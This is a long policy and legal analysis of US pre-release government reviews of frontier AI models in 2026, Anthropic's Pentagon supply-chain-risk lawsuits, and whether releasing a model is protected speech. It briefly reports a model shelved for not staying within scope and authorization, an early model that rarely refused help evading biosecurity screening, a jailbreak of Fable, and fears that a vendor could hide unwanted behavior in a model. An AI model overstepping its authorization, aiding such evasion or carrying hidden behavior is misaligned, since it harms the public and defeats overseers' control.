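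How long reviews take depends partly on how well Congress funds the testers. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do what Trump's AI Action Plan asks of it, according to Axios. Slow reviews make cooperation more burdensome for developers, even if officials never intend to delay a release.

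### Releases since the June order

The public evidence on which later models the government reviewed is patchy.

| Model | Release | US review before public release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 (limited), July 9 (public) | Yes | About a month of previews, then 13 days of limited access |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By September 3 | Not known | Not known |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 (limited), wider release planned within days | Yes, under the framework | Not disclosed |
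| Claude Fable 5.2 | By mid-November | Not known | Not known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Not known | Not known |

GPT-6 Astra is the only one of these models that a developer is known to have submitted under the finished framework (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the process "a very good partnership" but would not explain how it worked, saying he didn't want to misstate its nuances. He told reporters that the government had asked for no changes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

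OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of business customers, including members of its Daybreak cybersecurity program. This resembles the trusted-partner stage in the June order, but it is weak evidence that officials required such a stage, because OpenAI had its own reasons to limit access. It was short of computing capacity for such a large model, and Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity.

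GPT-6.2 Astra also reached that level, so it seems to be the kind of model the framework was written for. Yet OpenAI released it on the same day to paying users of ChatGPT Work and its Codex coding tool and to outside developers, with no sign of an earlier partner stage (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Other testers did have the model before release. SecureBio, a private group that studies biological risks, received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI's safety report on the model also includes findings from Britain's AI Security Institute (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). American officials could have tested it in the same weeks, but neither they nor OpenAI appears to have said whether that happened.

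Anthropic released its 5.1 model as Fable 5.1, which is for general use and has extra safeguards, and as Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted individuals and organizations. The company presents the vetting as part of its own trusted access programs. It is not public whether the US government reviewed Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.2.

In the one documented refusal of a pre-release test, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The case is weak evidence that a developer can comfortably refuse a government, because the Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, and Anthropic may have been complying with that request.

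No developer is publicly known to have refused an American review and then released the model anyway. This is limited evidence, because a refusal would probably be made in a private phone call or email that neither side would have much reason to announce. The lack of known refusals also doesn't show why developers take part. They may do so because the process is only a small burden, or because they fear what would happen if they refused.

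### Delays the companies chose

As far as anyone has reported, some of the best-known delays of 2026 did not result from a government request. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). OpenAI had also slowed GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing once it realized how good the model might be at hacking, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

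On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

These models don't belong in a count of delayed models meant to measure government control. They do support the view that the reviews are mild, because they show that both companies will accept delays of several weeks for safety reasons. A lab that already expects to spend that long testing a model may not much mind officials testing it at the same time.

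### Why developers might want to take part

A tester can find a flaw while the developer still has time to fix it quietly. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with some of its outer safeguards turned off and found that it rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio is a private organization, so a developer can get this kind of early warning without the government. But government testers can use classified knowledge of what foreign hackers are doing, which private testers usually can't.

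Taking part also gives a company a say in the rules. OpenAI said in June that it was accepting the GPT-5.6 limit while it worked with the administration on the framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were later able to comment on the draft. A lab that had refused to cooperate might still have received a copy, but would have been in a poor position to ask for changes.

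A review can also be useful for public relations. Brockman told reporters that the government had found nothing to change in GPT-6 Astra, using the result to reassure customers about a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Altman told CNBC that companies need to be confident in their safety claims "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". The government has not published the standard it tests against, so outsiders cannot check how reassuring the review should be.

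The large labs may also gain an advantage over their rivals. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that they have read the unpublished rules. Experience with the process would add to that advantage. After the GPT-5.6 review, Altman expected the next one to be "much smoother" because OpenAI now understood the process. These advantages do not show that OpenAI joined to keep competitors out, and its complaints in June suggest that it would have preferred a lighter process.

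### Who is left outside

The framework exempts American open-weight models, so their developers currently have nothing to refuse. If officials narrowed the exemption, these developers would face rules that most of them did not help write and may never have seen.

A small company with a closed model could be in a worse position. Suppose a 40-person startup trains a model that turns out to be exceptionally good at hacking. It could ask the government whether the model is covered, as the June order allows. OpenAI could afford to keep experts in Washington for as long as officials had questions, but the startup might have to send the few people who were supposed to be finishing the product. A delay of several weeks could also seriously hurt a company with one model and little cash.

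Customers have even less say than developers. The 20 or so companies that received GPT-5.6 on June 26 could use it to look for holes in their software almost two weeks before anyone else. A hospital that wasn't on the list couldn't get the model early, even if OpenAI was willing to sell it access.

Chinese developers are outside the process. Gizmodo reports that cybersecurity experts worry Chinese labs would press ahead while American labs tried to work out what was allowed. A 13-day limit would not affect that competition much, but repeated or open-ended limits could.

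### The argument over "de facto licensing"

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, was among the first to say that the government had started licensing models. After the Mythos objection in April, he described "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In a June 26 post for the Foundation for American Innovation, he called the June order involuntary licensing. He thought the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right.

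The GPT-5.6 launch strengthened this argument considerably, because OpenAI also had to wait. Until then, the administration might simply have been treating Anthropic badly because of their quarrel over military use, but OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from the request to OpenAI that Anthropic was not a special case.

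The Center for American Progress argues that a program is voluntary in name only if the government punishes companies that do not go along with it. It calls the export controls on Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every later frontier model. It also worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing the model of a rival in which his family had invested, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

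Much of the criticism is about the lack of rules more than the reviews themselves. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions with few published standards. In the Fable dispute, for example, there was no agreed scale for judging how serious the reported jailbreak was. One person familiar with the events told Axios that such a scale might have made the export controls unnecessary.

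There is a case that companies cooperate by choice and that the government asks little of them. The White House has said that companies make their own release decisions. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 on general sale within two weeks. Altman called the process "very productive", and the later review of GPT-6 Astra apparently led to no changes. No one has reported officials asking a lab to limit a release since the framework was finished. A responsible company also has an obvious reason to cooperate, because these models can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws.

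The executives' praise should not count for much, because they depend on the goodwill of the officials they are praising. Altman's complaints in June are better evidence of what he thought, since they risked annoying those officials. Some other supporters endorse the aim of the reviews, which does not show that a company can decline them. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, told Axios that the administration's efforts to set rules were right for both the companies and the government, but that the country "should never have been here". Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, also thought that companies should not decide alone how to deploy models like Mythos, but he criticized the White House for improvising.

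The two sides mostly agree about what happened, but they disagree about what would happen to a lab that declined a review of a model as capable as Mythos. No lab is known to have done so, but Kessler, the head of the export bureau, gave Congress a warning in July that suggests such a lab might face restrictions. Testing therefore looks mandatory in practice for the leading closed-model labs, at least when officials already suspect that a model is dangerous.

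Calling the testing a licensing system is a stronger claim, because officials must then be able to withhold permission after the test. The term fits the GPT-5.6 launch fairly well, since OpenAI held back the public release until the government was satisfied. There is too little evidence since August to show whether the process still works that way. The framework's text could help settle this by showing whether a lab may release its model once the agreed period is over, whatever the testers found.

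## When official pressure becomes unlawful coercion

An official who asks an AI developer to delay a launch can violate the First Amendment even though the developer is legally free to refuse. Officials may argue, criticize and ask for help, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. If releasing a model counts as speech, which is a separate question, a court would have to decide whether the official had made a request or a threat.

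### Three Supreme Court cases

In 1956, Rhode Island set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unfit for young readers. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices. The commission thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and said it could recommend obscenity prosecutions to the attorney general. Local police also received the lists, and an officer would usually visit the firm to ask what it had done in response. Silverstein stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies.

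Rhode Island's highest court pointed out that Silverstein could have ignored the notices without breaking any law. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court accepted this but held that the firm's compliance "was not voluntary", because people take "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution seriously. The publishers won, although nobody had banned a book or prosecuted a seller. By the same reasoning, the word "voluntary" in the June 2026 order would not protect an official who used threats to carry it out. The Court left officials free to talk informally with a business if they genuinely want to help it obey the law.

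*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. According to the National Rifle Association's complaint, she told them she would be less interested in pursuing their breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent letters urging the companies she regulated to review their ties to such groups.

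The Court held unanimously that the complaint described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff has to show conduct that, viewed in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" and that aimed to punish or suppress speech. Vullo was free to criticize the NRA forcefully. But she could not trade leniency for help in silencing it, even though some of the insurance really was illegal. (In 2025, an appeals court still threw out the claim against her for damages, finding that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable.)

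In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, claiming that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs had not shown that pressure from a particular official, rather than a platform's own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and some had started before the officials contacted them.

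In all three cases, officials pressured an intermediary. The closest AI equivalent would be asking a cloud company to stop hosting another company's model. A developer that officials pressed directly could testify about why it gave in, so it would have less trouble than the *Murthy* plaintiffs in proving what caused the delay. Its customers would have about as much trouble as those plaintiffs, particularly if the developer also had safety reasons for waiting.

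### How the factors apply to a launch request

Lower courts usually weigh four factors: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court treated these as a useful guide rather than a checklist. The request that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 launch in June 2026 is the best-documented case to apply these factors to.

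Press accounts describe the wording as a request, which favors the government. Polite wording is weak evidence, though, because the Rhode Island commission's coercive notices were polite too. Nobody has published the messages from the two White House offices that approached OpenAI, or any notes of Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 24 call with Sam Altman. Those records would show whether officials asked the company to wait or told it that it could not launch.

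OpenAI would have a good argument on power. The White House offices themselves could not penalize a developer, but Lutnick had used export controls against Anthropic 12 days before the call. Courts do not require an official to have direct authority. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled against an Illinois sheriff who had pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop processing payments for a classified advertising site, even though he had no power to regulate either company. It would help to know whether the White House and the Commerce Department had discussed what to do if OpenAI refused.

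OpenAI's reaction is harder to interpret because it publicly both complained about the process and praised it, and because a company that depends on officials' goodwill is unlikely to accuse them of threats. Internal emails would be better evidence. The wholesaler in *Bantam Books* testified that it had complied to avoid going to court, but nobody at OpenAI has given comparable testimony.

Courts often give the most weight to whether an official mentioned consequences. No report indicates that anyone told OpenAI what would happen if it launched anyway. The July warning to Congress from Kessler, the head of the export bureau, could become evidence about later requests. The government would reply that he was answering a lawmaker's question about the law, not threatening a particular company over a particular launch.

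A complaint based on the GPT-5.6 facts might survive a motion to dismiss, since judges at that stage assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Winning would be much harder without the private messages. OpenAI would also have to show that officials meant to suppress expression, and the officials would answer that they wanted to keep a hacking tool away from criminals.

### Anthropic's dispute over military use

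The fullest court record of official pressure on an AI developer comes from a dispute about military use rather than testing. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a top secret facility clearance and won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

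In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

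Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum on February 24, 2026. If Anthropic did not accept the new term by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

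The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated projects.

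The designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive systems because an adversary might use the supplier's products for sabotage or spying. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company to have received it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The Pentagon relied on two statutes. The first, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, grew out of congressional concern in 2010 about global technology supply chains. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9.

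In the California case, Anthropic claimed that the government had retaliated against it for its speech and had given it no chance to respond before punishing it. It also argued that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers under Section 3252 and acted arbitrarily, and that the president had no authority to issue the stop order and the agencies had none to carry it out. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and it estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

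Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, blocking the stop order, the contractor ban and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that she called punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government in the press "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She also thought the company would probably win on due process, and saw no evidence that insisting on usage limits made it a likely saboteur. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) still allowed the Pentagon to switch to another AI provider by lawful means.

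On August 27, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on every claim except the one about the president's authority. She did not rule against some agencies, because they had taken no final action. She set aside the designation and the contractor ban, and permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures.

### What a retaliation claim must prove

Under the test Lin applied, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government responded in a way that would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

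The Pentagon argued that a dispute over contract terms involves no speech. Citing *Vullo*, Lin disagreed because Amodei had publicly discussed how the government should use AI. The government did not contest that its measures would discourage others from speaking. Lin also had unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's attitude and politics in the announcements, and a Pentagon memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

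The government also failed to convince her that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The day after the formal designation, the official who had written the risk memo told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

A retaliation claim requires an actual punishment and depends on the official's real motive. A coercion claim requires only a threat that the recipient could reasonably understand as one, as long as the official aimed to suppress speech. If officials had told OpenAI that it would lose its contracts unless it held back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had complied, the company would have a coercion claim but probably not a retaliation claim. If they had instead canceled its contracts without warning because Altman complained, OpenAI could claim retaliation.

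Hegseth's ultimatum had nearly everything a coercion claim requires, including a deadline, an official with power over the company and explicit consequences. But he was demanding different contract terms, not telling Amodei to stop talking. The punishment that followed Amodei's public refusal was easier to connect to speech.

The June 12 directive would make a weaker retaliation case. The digital rights group EFF said the export controls might have been another attempt to punish Anthropic, or a misguided security measure. Lutnick did not criticize the company's opinions in the published parts of his letter, and Amazon's report of a way to bypass the safeguards gave officials another reason to act. To win, Anthropic would need evidence that the earlier quarrel influenced the decision.

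### Where the appeals stand

In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology in wartime, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the designation two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing national security work. The majority also rejected the company's First Amendment and due process claims.

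On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

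| Court | What it is reviewing | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Northern District of California | The stop order, the contractor ban and the Section 3252 designation | Judgment for Anthropic on August 27, with a permanent injunction |
| Ninth Circuit | The government's appeal against the March preliminary injunction | Paused since April to await the D.C. Circuit; still open in October |
| D.C. Circuit | The designation under the 2018 law | Upheld on September 25; request for rehearing undecided as of November 20 |

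The November date comes from Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. But three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

The Ninth Circuit appeal may no longer matter much, because the final judgment replaced the preliminary injunction. Axios expected the government to appeal the August judgment as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), and the deadline was October 26. The Clearinghouse's October 19 summary mentions no such appeal, but the government still had a week to file one, so it is unclear whether it did.

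For now, Anthropic has won against the government-wide ban but remains shut out of Pentagon work. The two rulings are partly compatible, since the D.C. Circuit considered only the department's own supply chain, while Lin also considered civilian agencies and private business. But they conflict on the central factual issue. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while the D.C. Circuit found ample support for the department's concern.

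### The government's side

Judges know much less than the Pentagon about military risks and usually defer to it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges at the May hearing in Washington suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough for the designation. The Ninth Circuit also deferred in another 2026 case, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. It found that hostile remarks in talking points accompanying an executive order did not prove retaliation, because the order had a legitimate national security basis and the president would have issued it anyway.

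In the California case, the Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the department was running it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide unwanted behavior in a future version. This concern is more serious because testers cannot rule out every hidden behavior in a large model. But the government conceded that the same risk exists with any other company's model, so it had to explain why it distrusted Anthropic in particular.

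The government has a stronger argument that it is free to choose its suppliers. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could pick its own AI vendor, and nothing in the Constitution requires it to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. But she objected to measures that went beyond the Pentagon's own purchasing. She held that the balancing test for contractors' speech in *Umbehr* did not apply to a ban on private companies doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and that the government would have lost even if it did.

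The D.C. Circuit's ruling could become relevant to pre-release testing if a developer refused a test. The Pentagon might exclude the developer's models from its systems under the 2018 law, arguing that it could no longer trust them. The developer could reply that the department can test any model it buys before using it. Under the September ruling, the department would have a reasonable chance of winning, at least for its own supply chain. The ruling would not help officials stop the developer from selling to the public.

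### Can punishing one company threaten another?

Suppose that a few months after the government punishes Anthropic, an official politely asks another developer to postpone a launch. The official mentions no consequences, but the developer's lawyers have read about the punishment and advise it to comply.

The developer could argue that *Vullo* requires courts to consider the context. The Supreme Court criticized the lower court for looking at each allegation in isolation, and read Vullo's letters alongside her private meeting and her enforcement actions. Lin's findings would also help the developer. She concluded that officials had tried to make a public example of Anthropic, a tactic that "by definition, operates by deterring third-party behavior", and that the intended audience was presumably other AI companies and defense contractors. Trade associations told her that their members feared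 similar treatment.

A court has good reasons to be cautious about treating a request as a threat because of earlier punishment. If any earlier punishment were enough, officials could hardly ask an industry for help after taking action against one of its members. The February measures also came from different officials and concerned a different demand. A court had blocked most of them by June, so a developer might reasonably have concluded that judges would protect it too.

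The June 12 directive is more useful to OpenAI than the supply chain designation. Lutnick signed it, he spoke to Altman less than two weeks later, and both episodes involved the release of models with advanced hacking abilities. The directive also followed a deadline that Anthropic had missed. A court could reasonably find that Altman understood what Lutnick could do, even if Lutnick never mentioned it.

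That probably would not prove coercion by itself, but it could decide a close case if the private messages contained even a mild warning. It would matter less for a launch in December 2026, because the Commerce Department withdrew the controls in June and no one has reported a similar order against an American developer since. OpenAI would also have to tell a court that it had felt threatened, which it has not said in public.

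## Whether releasing a model counts as speech

A developer can use the First Amendment to challenge an order to hold back a model only if the order restricts speech. No court has decided whether releasing a model is speech, and the answer may differ for different parts of a release. A lab might publish a research paper and source code. It might also post the model weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and let customers send the model questions. An order delaying the release could block all of this or only part of it.

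Courts distinguish between what the First Amendment covers and what it protects. If it covers something, the government has to justify restricting it, but courts will uphold the restriction if the justification is good enough.

### Research papers and source code

A paper explaining how a lab trained its model is ordinary writing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find broad precedent for protecting academic research, though they think courts might give a company's research less protection. The government could argue that a particular paper is too dangerous to publish, but it would be seeking an exception to free speech protection rather than disputing that the paper is speech. Protection for the paper is of little help to a developer when officials delay a launch, because the developer could usually publish the paper and still have to keep the model offline.

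Source code is harder to classify because people read it and computers run it. The leading cases arose from 1990s export rules that required a license to send encryption software abroad or post it online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper about it.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. It held that the licensing rule was a prior restraint because the rule gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants too few procedural safeguards. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was a tool for building a machine. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group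 of judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The opinion therefore binds no court, although judges still read it for its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, faced the same rules when he wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code but required a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. It left the rules in place and sent the case back for a lower court to review them under intermediate scrutiny, a test the government can often pass.

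In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a magazine for hackers, under a copyright statute for posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech when it conveys information to another programmer. But it upheld the order to take the program down because the statute targeted what the program made a computer do, and the court held that this "functional capability is not speech".

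Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a language model. Engineers write them in Python, a language people can read, and students learn similar techniques in graduate courses. The government's best reply is that a commercial lab uses its code to run a business and rarely shows it to outsiders, whereas Bernstein and Junger were academics who wanted to publish. A lab that wanted to publish its training code would be in much the same position as Bernstein and Junger, but most frontier launches do not include training code.

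### The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files

A 2026 decision makes it harder for developers to argue simply that code is speech. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D printing guns, including an untraceable plastic pistol. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. The company and a gun rights group sued.

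On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled unanimously for New Jersey. Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion is in the appendix to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review the case. She wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code but that courts cannot assume it does, because some code is purely functional. She rejected the comparison between code and a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while running a program often is not. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she added that nobody has a First Amendment right to rob a bank, even if doing so may be the best way to teach someone how.

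The ruling directs courts to consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or the object code that computers run;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom;
- what the code is for;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The court did not decide whether the gun files would pass this test, because the complaint did not explain which files did what and the plaintiffs had turned down a chance to add details. A developer that described its code more fully could still win in the Third Circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interprets the ruling as improving tech companies' chances of protecting their code, if judges find it expressive enough.

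Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to review the decision. It argues that courts should consider what code does only later, when they decide whether the government has justified the restriction. It points out that courts already take this approach to threats and incitement, which count as speech even though they cause harm. New Jersey at first declined to respond. The docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), shows that the Court requested a response on September 24 and that the state filed its opposition on November 25. By early December, the Court had not announced whether it would take the case. The request for a response suggests some interest, but the Court turns down most petitions, and half of this one concerns whether the case belongs in Texas or New Jersey.

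The courts' disagreement affects whether the government or the AI developer must produce evidence first. Under *Junger*, the government has to justify restricting source code from the start, while the Third Circuit's approach requires the developer to show first that people use the code to communicate. According to the petition, a federal court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's approach two weeks after the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, where *Bernstein* no longer binds judges, so a court there could adopt either approach.

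### Model weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. They argue that people do not read or debate trillions of individual numbers the way cryptographers debated Snuffle, and that the numbers instruct a machine rather than inform a person. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive although its elevator shafts and fire exits are not.

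They also compare weights to object code, and mistakenly write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*. As the Third Circuit noted, the *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on object code, because it had no evidence of anyone using object code to express ideas. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit did treat object code as speech between programmers.

Their main argument holds despite the mistake. Most of the Third Circuit's questions favor the government when applied to weights, which nobody can read directly and which developers mainly use to run a product. A developer would do best to answer with evidence, as Bernstein did. Researchers download weights to repeat one another's experiments, look for biases and study how a model represents ideas. If a lab posts the weights with a paper, readers can check the paper's claims.

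The developer could add that training a model involves choices about its tone and values. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies express themselves when they decide which posts to show, even though software carries out the decisions. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether this would still be true if a company left the decisions to an AI system. Similarly, a developer can say it chose to make its model polite and cautious, but it would have trouble showing that it chose to make the model good at breaking into networks, because that ability can emerge from general training in programming.

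EFF, which fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, says that "code is still speech". It argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns, since people need such software to communicate and to protect their computers. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify some limited regulation. But it does not discuss model weights separately from other software, so it does not answer the objection that nobody reads them.

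The precedents slightly favor Mark and Scher on weights alone, but context could change the result. A court would probably see more expression in researchers posting weights for others to study than in a company copying the same weights to a rented server. The argument that weights themselves are speech is therefore strongest for open-weight releases, and the framework exempts American open-weight models.

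### Access to a hosted model

The government could argue that access to a closed model is a commercial service, like renting out a printing press, and that it is regulating a business rather than what customers write. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York tried to close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the closure.

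The developer can answer that officials can suppress speech by restricting the tools people use for it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers. Cutting off a hosted model likewise cuts off everything it would have written for its users. *Arcara* is also a poor comparison, because the prostitution at the bookstore had nothing to do with the books, while officials would be delaying a model because of what it can produce.

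Whether giving customers access to a model counts as speech depends largely on whether the model's output is speech. The same model can write an essay on the French Revolution for a customer to read, or send commands to other computers if she tells it to attack a practice network. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit treated a programmer's instructions to a computer as unprotected.

The same court had earlier ruled in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) on a program that generated buy and sell signals for currency traders. The sellers had told customers to follow the signals without using their own judgment, and the court held that the First Amendment did not cover a program sold for that purpose. An AI agent that carries out a cyberattack step by step leaves even less to human judgment. The National Security Agency measures this kind of ability under the June order, so the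 government would have a good argument that its concern is with actions rather than speech.

The argument would be more convincing if officials restricted only the dangerous actions. A delayed launch also keeps customers from getting the essay.

### What a model writes

The best-known ruling on chatbot output came in a suit for damages against Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024, following long conversations with one of its chatbots, which was based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the company compared its chatbots to the characters players meet in video games. The Supreme Court had held in 2011 that the First Amendment protects video games.

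On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let the case go ahead. Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* quotes her as "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she allowed the company to raise its users' First Amendment right to receive that output.

The ruling is a weak precedent. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's decision on an early motion, and Conway left open the possibility of changing her mind. On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free speech group FIRE called her First Amendment analysis cursory. It also filed a brief supporting an immediate appeal, which a defendant does not automatically get at that stage. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the question.

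Garcia's lawyers had argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a person's intent to communicate. They relied on a 1983 appeals court case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners objected to paying for a business license. The judges doubted that a cat had free speech rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Character Technologies replied that the case had little to do with chatbots. The lawyers' objection is still serious, because no employee of an AI lab writes or approves a particular answer, or even knows what it will be.

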